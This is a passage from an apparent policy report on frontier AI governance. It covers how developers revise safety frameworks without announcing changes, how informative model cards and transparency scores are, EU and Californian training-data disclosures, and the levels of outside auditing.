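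Parts of the scheme do reward independent thought. There are marks for explaining why a risk is left out, for looking beyond known risks, and for justifying a departure from what other companies do. Some criteria allow for different routes to the same goal, so a developer can get full credit by having outsiders run its evaluations. Good ideas also came from companies that the study doesn't count among the five leaders. They had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. NVIDIA, for example, committed itself to regular safety drills. (It may be easier to make such promises when a company doesn't expect to build the most dangerous models.)

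Cohere's score on the criterion for justifying exclusions is harder to defend. Cohere left radiological and nuclear risks out of its framework, along with the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, explaining that research on how likely these dangers are was still immature. That is a weak reason, since immature research can't show that a risk is small, but a reader can at least argue with it. Most developers left risks out without any explanation, yet Cohere scored no more than 10%, in the same range as developers that had explained nothing.

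Rankings also depend on what the scorer chooses to count. The SaferAI study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers company behaviour more broadly, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The SaferAI study is therefore more useful for finding gaps in a particular framework than for deciding which company is safest. A list of criteria like this does little harm while several groups publish different ones. If a regulator adopted one as its marking scheme, developers would have a strong incentive to write their frameworks to match it.

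A score also stops applying when the framework changes. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced in February 2026. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. Between the two, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI never explained the change, so outsiders can't tell whether it dropped the thresholds because it thought they were badly chosen or because a model had crossed them.

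### Measuring changes that nobody announced

Zhu examined how much of a revision a reader could learn from the developer's own account of it, which might be a list of changes, an announcement or a *redline* (a copy of the document with every edit marked). The study covers 710 commitments in twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers. A commitment is any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, however weakly. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm it is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result.

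Zhu sorted the material changes into three kinds:

- *Announced.* Meta used to say that it would not release a model with a high risk rating. It now says that it may release one with enough safeguards, and its list of changes says so plainly.
- *Partially announced.* Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its list of changes mentions "adjusting the update cadence" without saying in which direction.
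- *Silent.* OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. It kept only a weaker clause about third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentions this.

If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number that are silent, the *silent revision rate* has two forms:

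strict rate = (*S* + *P*) ÷ *M*

lenient rate = *S* ÷ *M*

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. These eight contained 392 material changes. Developers announced 134 of them only partially, naming the general subject without saying how it had changed, and made another 118 silently. Together, these two groups make up 64% of the changes (the strict rate), while silent changes alone make up 30% (the lenient rate).

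| Revision | Form of the account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened or removed, as a share of changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
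| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | None | 88 | – | – | 65% |

Lists did slightly better than prose, with strict rates of 61% and 70%, but eight revisions are too few to show that the difference is real. Longer accounts weren't reliably better either. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave less out, though that pattern is also based on eight cases.

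Some changes to frameworks came without a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with a different text under the same label. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available, but the replacement dropped those that would only match them.

### Did the promises get weaker?

Across all twelve revisions, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments. In 230 cases (75%), they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict measure, they did not announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

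The 75% figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments. If all of them count as strengthenings, weakenings make up only 48% of the total, so it is too simple to say that developers mostly weaken their frameworks. New commitments don't necessarily make up for the loss of old ones, though, since a developer could add ten minor commitments and drop an important one. Zhu also counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings. Excluding those 54 changes lowers the 75% to 70%.

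On the lenient measure, developers failed to mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, so they were about equally likely to mention the subject in either case. But they were less likely to say that a commitment had become weaker than to say that one had become stronger.

Zhu considers two explanations for the unannounced changes. People who write a list of changes may remember the themes they had in mind and overlook the individual promises that changed with them. That would explain why the lists omit so much, but not why they omit weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones. Zhu attributes that difference to decoupling, Meyer and Rowan's term for practice drifting away from official procedure. This gives the first explanation too little weight, because staff who are proud of a new safeguard will naturally describe it more clearly than a deadline they relaxed. Companies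 also left 52% of strengthenings unannounced, which they would be unlikely to do if they cared only about looking good.

### When the regulator's wording replaces the developer's

Microsoft said it had adjusted its review schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". The new schedule is the legal minimum, since the EU Code asks signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and California also requires a yearly review.

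xAI once had a numerical condition for releasing a model, which was that it should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In June 2026 the company replaced this with a statement that it applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of safety, both to each risk and to systemic risk overall. That closely follows the Code, whose safety chapter xAI has signed. The old threshold was a poor one, because a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would have passed. But anyone could see that it was poor, and could check a model against it. The new sentence would fit any developer that had signed the Code.

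Two examples can't show how common this is, but they do show that a legal requirement can lead a developer to weaken its own text to match the law, as well as to strengthen it. They also show that the revised text may look more professional than the original.

### How far to trust the count

Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the first round of coding with Zhu, who then reviewed the difficult cases. Three fresh runs of Claude repeated the work, another round recoded the disputed cases without access to the earlier answers, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. No human other than Zhu coded anything independently. Zhu also wrote the rules and made the final decisions, and says that no check tested whether the coding was independent of the study's hypothesis. A further weakness is that all the models used as checkers were Claude models, and Anthropic is one of the companies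 under study.

The models agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went, but less on whether the developer had announced it. For the changes where this last question arose, the two other Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's final codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is below the 0.667 that the scale's author requires for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partially announced, and the strict rate depends on that distinction. In the sample, though, the other models' strict rates were only three to six points lower than Zhu's.

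After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% in an earlier round of coding to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. So the finding that developers don't clearly announce most changes is fairly solid, but the estimated share of changes they never mention depends heavily on how generously one reads vague sentences.

The results also depend on how Zhu divides up the text. Splitting one promise into three raises the count of silent changes if the developer mentions them only as a group. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49%. Nobody has measured these rates for other kinds of documents, such as insurers' risk policies, so 64% may be normal.

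### A worked example: Anthropic's policy of February 2026

Anthropic made the best-known of these revisions. According to Williams and Freund, its original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic had already softened that promise once, in version 2.0 of the policy, published in October 2024. There it said that if it lacked the required safeguards for a model it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and it let the chief executive and one other officer approve temporary measures. According to Zhu, Anthropic's account of that revision didn't mention the change.

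Version 2.2 still contained a firm promise that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stricter security, Anthropic would stop training until that security was ready. Anthropic also said it would delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if nothing else could make the model secure enough. As an exception to these promises, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor had built, or was about to build, an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

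Version 3.0 reversed this. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. It replaced the old requirements with recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to following alone. It also publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, and the Risk Reports, where it can say openly when it thinks the risk is high.

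When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of using it. Its main reason for the change, which also appears in the later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

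A promise to stop arguably matters most when competitors won't. If Anthropic delays only when it is well ahead, the promise doesn't apply when the race is close and the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is ahead. Stelling and colleagues warn that developers who tie their standards to competitors' can end up lowering them together, and marginal-risk clauses might have this effect. Anthropic's old policy had a similar exception, but Anthropic could use it only if a competitor without equivalent safeguards had reached the same level of danger or was about to. Under the new policy, uncertainty about a competitor's progress may be enough.

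Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic finds it can't properly secure a new model, and a competitor is three months behind. Under the old policy, it would have to stop training unless the exception for less careful competitors applied. If it continued without that exception, any employee could point to the broken promise. Under the new policy, it may continue but must publish a Risk Report explaining its view of the danger. Outsiders would learn more about the risk but have less power to object. Whether that is a good exchange depends on whether anybody acts on the report and whether the old promise would have held. If the company was going to abandon the promise under pressure, it has at least told the public beforehand by changing the policy.

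### What readers could see of the change

Anthropic explained this revision in more than 14,000 words, the longest explanation in Zhu's study. Any reader of it would learn that the company had loosened its promise to pause. But the explanation made only 28 of the revision's 86 material changes clear. It mentioned the general subject of 31 more and didn't cover the other 27.

One of those 27 was the loss of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but for which Anthropic hadn't yet worked out a threshold. The promise was modest, but it dealt with unfamiliar dangers, an area where Stelling and colleagues found almost nothing in any framework. Another concerned security audits. Version 2.2 described independent checks of the company's threat analysis and tests by renowned outside experts. Zhu found what remained of this in the separate compliance framework,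 though nothing in the account directed readers there. That framework says more briefly that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed.

The old policy also required a full assessment whenever a model became notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or when six months' worth of improvements had accumulated. The account gave the new timetable for Risk Reports, one every three to six months, but didn't mention that the computing trigger had been removed.

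Anthropic usually makes such changes easy to find. It has published redlines for five of its revisions, and its policy page offers them beside versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It published none for version 3.0, which changed far more. To test what a redline adds, Zhu traced the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, in full. The redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries left two of them unannounced on the strict measure.

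A redline would have been less useful for version 3.0 than it was for 3.1, where it marked 15 passages that a patient reader can get through in half an hour. Anthropic rebuilt the policy for 3.0, so a redline would have marked most of the document and left readers to work out which deleted promises remained in another form. A redline also doesn't show whether a change corrects a date or abandons a commitment. When a policy is rewritten, readers need a list of changes made by someone who understands both versions.

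### A reason is not a list

California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification. The EU Code requires a changelog that says how and why the framework has changed. Zhu argues that both require the wrong thing, since a developer can satisfy them with a general explanation. Microsoft's statement that it was aligning its schedule with regulatory obligations is such an explanation, and it is true as far as anyone knows. A list of changes would have had to include the fact that Microsoft weakened its commitment to review the framework, from every six months to at least every twelve.

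A reader needs the reason for a change to judge whether it was sensible, but first needs to know that the change happened. An auditor who works only from the current text will assume that unannounced changes were always there. The requirement to justify changes doesn't seem to have made them easier to follow so far. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions that developers finished before California's law took effect, and 67% in the five that came after. The increase means little with so few revisions, but there is no sign of improvement.

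Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Anthropic's 86 changes would fill a few pages, a small burden for a company that had already written 14,000 words. A harder problem is that SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", so a developer could keep the list short by interpreting the term narrowly. A redline published alongside the list would expose this, because readers could look for marked changes that the list left out. International insurance supervisors similarly recommend that insurers submit each year's report with tracked changes.

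Developers may also disagree with critics about whether a change strengthens or weakens a framework. Anthropic replaced a trigger for assessments based on computing power with a fixed timetable. Zhu codes this as a weakening, but the timetable could produce more assessments than the trigger would have in a year when computing power grows slowly. The list would be better if it quoted both versions and let the developer argue its case, so that readers could reject the label.

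A duty to list changes might discourage developers from making commitments, because they would have to disclose any they later dropped. This deterrent is probably small compared with the fear of fines. The list would also give developers credit for improvements they currently fail to mention.

The AI Office could compare versions of the frameworks without new rules, because it already receives every signatory's framework and every update, and it could ask about the changes it finds. People outside the office depend on developers to keep old versions available, which Anthropic does less well for its binding document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, than for its voluntary one. The binding framework's changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but when Zhu looked for the first three, they were no longer on the site that hosts it.

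The changelog shows that Anthropic carried its threshold for automated AI research over into the document that California can enforce, as a tier within sabotage and loss of control, and that it revised the tier in July to match the voluntary policy. In the entry for March 2026, Anthropic says only that it revised the tiers in all four risk categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the December text, a reader can't tell whether the company raised the thresholds or lowered them. Anyone who wants to know what Anthropic had promised California in April 2026, perhaps because of something that happened that month, would need a copy that somebody happened to save. Keeping old versions online would cost a developer almost nothing, and regulators could require it now.

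## How much do model cards, system cards and standard forms tell a reader?

Developers report what they found in a particular model in its model card or system card, not in their framework. Researchers have studied many more model cards than frameworks, because thousands of small developers also publish model cards.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards with headings such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". The cards spread after Hugging Face adopted them. Hugging Face's standard templates may have sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers don't have to fill them in (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*).

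Many developers left sections of their model cards empty. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 cards from Hugging Face. Only 44.2% of models had a card, according to the summary in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, so a reader could usually learn more about how a model was built than about where it failed.

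In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) partly blamed the original model card design, which introduced ethical considerations as a vague idea at the end of the document. They compared ten cards with 26 sets of guidelines on AI ethics. All ten explained the quality of the training or test results, and six gave some assessment of the risks of using the model. Only one described measures to make the model more robust or less harmful. The sample is small, but half the cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, so the average card is probably worse.

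### More cards, and more words about safety

Chae and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in January 2026. About three-quarters of the cards included something specifically about safety. These figures can't be compared directly with the 44.2% in Liang's study, which also covered obscure models.

They then counted words related to safety, using risk categories from the US standards agency NIST. Words about information security appeared in 288 cards, and words about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256. The model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how often a card used such words. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of these words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

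Downloads are a poor measure of danger, so the lack of a link with popularity isn't a fault in itself. The link with the developer is more worrying, because if a company pastes the same safety paragraphs into every card, those paragraphs can't help a reader tell its dangerous models from its harmless ones.

Cards are also hard to compare because developers organise them differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in documents for five leading models and 100 cards from Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and even licences under eight. More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, its test scores and the computing power it needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

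System cards from the largest developers contain far more about danger, but each company emphasises different things. Mamirov and colleagues thought OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, including work by several outside groups. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 covered in the most depth how the model behaves when it acts on its own. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 gave more space to energy use and to ways of adapting the model. A reader couldn't tell by comparing the cards which of the three models was most likely to deceive its users.

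Mamirov and colleagues also built an automatic scorer and ran it on 50 models. For each topic, a program searches the web for documentation and three language models judge whether the coverage is detailed, superficial or absent, with the majority deciding. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most other providers were below 60%. The largest loss was on deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points. The whole exercise cost less than $3. (The write-up is careless in places: it gives the number of topics as 23 but lists 36.)

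### Is transparency getting worse?

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has scored leading companies on 100 indicators of transparency since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The three figures don't measure the same thing, so by themselves they don't show that transparency declined.

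Year-to-year changes in Foundation Model Transparency Index scores are an imperfect measure of changes in developers' transparency. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 2025 edition added new indicators, made several old ones harder to satisfy, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The rise in 2024 is also open to doubt, because the researchers searched for public information themselves in 2023, whereas developers supplied information directly in 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the year before but covered 14 companies instead of ten.

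Individual companies' scores are more reliable evidence than the average, though the changes to the indicators affect them too. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025 even though the standard became tougher, so the company almost certainly became more open.

The scores also depend on how much work a company puts into the index. Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, while the Stanford team wrote them for the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral. The companies that took part more actively scored considerably higher. Their higher scores can reflect real disclosure, because a company that answers a detailed questionnaire may publish facts it had never published before. But a low score can mean that the company lacked time for the questionnaire.

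Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the exact middle of the 2025 index. The index suggests that they want to avoid a low score but see little benefit in a high one. If so, they will disclose about as much as the public expects at a minimum, and a regulator could get them to disclose more by raising that minimum.

### Presence, completeness, specificity and truth

xAI was among the best-documented companies in the Atlas but shared last place with Midjourney in the Stanford index, published the same month. Stanford scored Grok 3, while the Atlas team reviewed the later Grok 4.1. The criteria also differed. Almost half of the Atlas score depends on whether documents cover severe risks and safety tests, while the Stanford index has covered topics such as the wages companies pay for labelling data.

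Neither study set out to check whether xAI's statements were true. A card's section on hacking is complete if it covers everything a reader needs, such as the tasks, results and safeguards, and specific if it gives details such as "the model solved 3 of 40 tasks". The section could be present, complete and specific but still be false if the model actually solved 12 tasks.

| Study | What it examined | What raises a score | What can slip through |
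|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Cards of 500 open-weight models | Words related to safety | A warning that reports no test |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Public documents on 50 models | Detail, as judged by three language models | Details that are wrong or beside the point |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Disclosures by 13 companies | Facts that satisfy each indicator | A false statement, or a candid one about a dangerous model |

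Automatic methods measure presence well and completeness fairly well. They are worse at measuring specificity, because a language model may rate a long paragraph as precise even when it is vague. Stanford's approach measures specificity better. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows that Google earned a point for disclosing the name of its web crawler and how websites can block it. A general statement about respecting publishers would not have been enough. None of these scores measures whether a disclosure is true, which only somebody who can see the developer's records or repeat the test can check.

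Because scoring is cheap, developers could also game it if they start to care about the result. A developer could run the Atlas program on its own draft for about six cents, see which topics lost points, add a paragraph on each and run it again. Mamirov and colleagues offer a dashboard for finding such gaps. An honest developer would use it to discover that it never tested for deception, but a less honest one would just add a paragraph about deception without doing the tests.

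### A worked example: two statements about risk

Chae and colleagues give "may generate harmful content" as a typical warning from cards for open-weight models. By contrast, the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, reports the results of a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out that the model needed its stricter safeguards, and released it with those safeguards.

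The generic warning would be just as true of any other language model. It mentions no test, so no result could have changed it, and the word "may" makes it nearly impossible to disprove. It also doesn't show that the developer did anything differently.

The statement about the trial is much more informative. Its figures are specific to one model, and the people who took part or graded the plans could contradict them. The result also led to stricter safeguards, which burden Anthropic because they take work and sometimes block harmless requests. However, Anthropic chose the test, and the groups were small enough that chance could explain part of the gap. The trial also assessed written plans, and someone with a good plan is still far from having a working weapon.

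Suppose a reader starts with a 10% estimate that a model is dangerous. The generic warning wouldn't change her estimate, because every developer could write it whatever the risk. If 60% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones would produce a gap as large as the one in the trial, Bayes' rule would raise her estimate to 40% (0.06 ÷ 0.15). These percentages are invented, and a specialist would argue about them, but "may generate harmful content" is too vague to dispute in the same way.

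### Twelve questions in California

Two laws about training data show what happens when a government sets the questions. Both require developers to describe something they would prefer to keep private, though neither concerns catastrophic risk.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve items. These include who owns the data, how much there is, whether any of it is under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains personal information. The law prescribes no layout and, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq, doesn't define how much detail is enough.

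OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words long. It covers all the company's systems together and touches on each of the twelve items, but names no datasets. OpenAI writes that its data "may be protected by copyright" and that some of it "may include personal information". About a fifth of the text describes how its systems enhance creativity and advance science.

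Anthropic answered item by item and gave more detail, such as its use of a web crawler, but it didn't name any datasets either. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, also numbered its answers. Asked how the data serves its models' purpose, it wrote in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) that the data furthers its mission to create "human-centered AI models" that unite emotional intelligence and IQ. Numbered headings make omissions easier to see, but these examples suggest they don't make the answers much more specific.

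Developers have reasons to keep their training data secret. Their choice of data helps make one model better than another, and disclosing a source can invite a lawsuit. xAI challenged the law in court, claiming that it forces companies to give up trade secrets. A standard as loose as "high-level summary" lets each company decide how much weight to give these concerns.

### The European form

The EU asks for similar information on a six-page form. Developers tick a size band for each kind of data, answer yes-or-no questions about its sources, give dates, name their crawlers and large public datasets, and describe the rest in their own words. They must publish the completed form, whereas they can keep the Model Documentation Form in their files. This duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones.

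For a year, the form had little effect. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future complained in December 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only brief descriptions of their data. When Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively in January 2026, they found five completed forms, none from a major developer. By 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office could begin to impose fines, the researchers had found 39, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By December they had found 80. Some of the increase comes from new models, but the timing suggests that developers waited to publish until they could be fined.

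*GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 64 grades. The lab grades each form with 242 measures that separate completeness from clarity and correctness. OpenAI's six graded forms all received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Forms from Anthropic, Google and Meta received C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness. The lab also lists 46 models that it believes should have a form but for which it couldn't find one.

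Pleias, a small developer, received A+ for both qualities on the same form, and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus came close, so the form doesn't prevent good answers. Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that openness is the main selling point of many such developers. A company that expects to be sued over some of its training material has much more to lose by naming it.

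The lab wants strong disclosure and suspects most companies of complying only superficially, so its grades aren't neutral, but its specific complaints are easy to check. As of August, no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form calls for them. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the version, so nobody could look up which pages they had used. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. Google covered a whole family of models with one form, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate forms that showed differences between related models.

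### Did fixed fields produce more than free text?

OpenAI answered both governments, so its two documents can be compared fairly directly. The European one is its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Subject | California, free text | EU, form for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Model | None named | GPT-6 Astra |
| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
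| Public datasets | None named | Common Crawl |
| Crawler | None named | GPTBot |
| Period | From about 2018 to now | Crawled data from March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Websites | None named | Kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" |
| User data | Yes, with an opt-out | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, made with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among others |

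The form produced more facts than the Californian text on most of these subjects, and one of them raises a new question about OpenAI's data collection. OpenAI told California that it began collecting data in about 2018, but the form gives a starting date of March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. OpenAI doesn't explain the date, though it may have obtained pages that somebody else had crawled.

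Europe also had the threat of large fines, while California's law has no penalty of its own, so the form may not be the only reason for the difference. OpenAI also completed the European form for two earlier models, in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). Comparing the three European forms avoids this problem because the developer, the law and the penalty are the same in each.

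OpenAI's descriptive answers are also identical, apart from the model's name, for three models released over nine months. They cover text, images, crawled websites and the removal of illegal content. Only the fields for dates, the models that generated synthetic data and the amount of video differ. The descriptions could all be accurate if OpenAI used the same kinds of data each time. But a reader who already had the form for GPT-5.2 would learn nothing new from the descriptions in the next two forms.

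The dates are more useful. The latest date OpenAI gives for its training data is more than three months before release for GPT-5.2, about two months for GPT-5.5 and exactly four weeks for GPT-6 Astra. Four weeks is also 20 working days, the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most safety evaluations. OpenAI may well have tested earlier versions while training continued. Still, an official reading this form, which has nothing to do with safety, would have a good reason to ask which version the testers had. (The wording is slippery here too. OpenAI writes that "some data" dates from no later than 6 August, which doesn't rule out later data.)

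Fixed fields can hide differences between developers. Maynard compared 11 completed forms and found that every developer ticked the box for public data, so that box doesn't distinguish them. The top size band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, and both a small open model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro fall into it. The question about training on users' data was more informative, because OpenAI and Meta ticked yes while three open developers ticked no. The form has no field for how much of each source a developer used, so a developer that licensed one archive gives the same answer as one that licensed ten thousand.

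Developers can also answer a different question from the one on the form. OpenAI lists types of website under "most relevant domain names". Asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders, it ticked "Other" rather than yes or no, and described partnerships that "may include" access to content. A fixed field helps only if the regulator returns answers like these for correction.

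The vagueness is partly deliberate. The AI Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and the Commission calls its template a "common minimal baseline". But OpenAI disclosed more in response to questions that called for a date, a number or a name than to requests for a description. A form for risk assessments might therefore include the date on which the developer set its threshold, the number of tests it ran, and the hours that experts spent trying to get dangerous help from the model. The form should still have space for the developer to describe a danger that doesn't fit any field, but the regulator shouldn't expect much from that space unless the developer wants to say something.

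### When a language model fills in the form

In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with them. Time pressure and technical complexity were among the reasons documentation stayed incomplete. Users made up for the gaps by running their own tests and comparing several sources. Most people invited to the survey didn't reply, and those who did may care more about documentation than those who didn't.

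Language models can now write much of a model card. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had one write cards for 48 models from the files and research papers that came with them. Of these cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and the typical faulty card had a mistake in one section. The generated cards differed most from the originals in sections that call for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. Some errors came from speculation that the sources didn't support.

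The conditions were favourable because Toma and colleagues started with the 1,000 most popular models and kept only those with long cards in English. Only 231 of 926 English cards had at least 1,000 words of description. Cards also came out better when the model had a research paper. A language model would have less information to draw on for the models that most need a card.

Machine-written cards could still be an improvement when a small developer would otherwise publish nothing. When the same researchers had a language model rearrange existing cards under standard headings, it typically lost only 4.5% of the information. Doing this for every card on Hugging Face would clear up much of the confusion over section names without asking developers to write anything new.

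A completed card may become weaker evidence that the developer was careful as language models make cards easier to write. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and a card takes two weeks to write. If 90% of careful developers write one and only 30% of careless ones do, then 75% of developers with a card are careful. Now suppose a language model cuts the work to ten minutes, and the shares rise to 98% and 90%. Then only 52% of developers with a card are careful, barely more than the 50% among all developers. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening. It would matter less for system cards from the largest developers, because running the tests takes them far more work than describing the results.

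Using language models to draft these documents could also make different developers' mistakes more alike. If several developers ask the same model to list their products' limitations, it may leave out the same one each time. And if a regulator or rating service uses language models to score the results, a document could be drafted and graded without anyone thinking about the risk.

Regulators should ask for things that a developer can't produce without doing the work, such as raw test results, samples of what the model wrote, or the names of the people who approved a threshold. Banning machine-written text would be impractical, and pointless where the facts are right. A language model can easily write that four biologists spent 60 hours with the model, but if they didn't, an inspector who asks to speak to them will find out.

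## What do outside checks find that the developers' own reports leave out?

No inspector routinely asks such questions yet, but since 2025 several outside groups have read developers' confidential evidence, tested their models and worked inside their offices. METR has done the most of this work in public. It has usually agreed with developers about how large a risk was, but found their evidence weaker than they had suggested.

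### Four ways to check a developer

Suppose a developer reports that it released a model because four biologists who spent 60 hours with it got usable help on 3 of 40 tasks. Any reader can ask whether 3 is a low number. A reviewer with the confidential records can check the scoring sheets and may count 12 tasks with usable help. An outsider with access to the model can set new tasks and may find that the biologists gave up too early. An auditor can ask for the minutes of the release meeting and may learn that managers had decided before the result came in.

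| Check | Access it needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | The published text | Contradictions, gaps in the argument, vague promises | A false figure |
| Reviewing it with confidential evidence | The unredacted report, the data behind it, answers from staff | Misreported results, unjustified redactions | Anything the developer never measured or didn't hand over |
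| Testing the model | The model, preferably with its safeguards switched off as well as on | Abilities and failures that the developer's tests missed | What the company does with its other models |
| Auditing the firm | Decision records, interviews, logs, accounts of computing power | Broken promises, models that nobody assessed | Skilful deception, unless the access is very deep |

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts outside audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. Its writers include staff of METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, which do this kind of work and so have an interest in more of it being done.

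- Level 1 takes from a few weeks to a few months. Auditors test one system, read a limited number of confidential documents and take most of what the company tells them on trust. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out.
- Level 2 takes months. Auditors read decision records, interview staff and rerun a sample of the company's own tests. They can catch carelessness, selective reporting and gaps between policy and practice, but only in the areas they sample.
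- Level 3 lasts for years. Auditors may examine anything, follow major decisions as the company makes them, and account for its computing power so that it can't easily train a large model in secret. Somebody other than the company pays.
- Level 4 never stops, and auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. They would make unannounced inspections and check the hardware itself, to reach the kind of certainty that governments want from an arms-control treaty.

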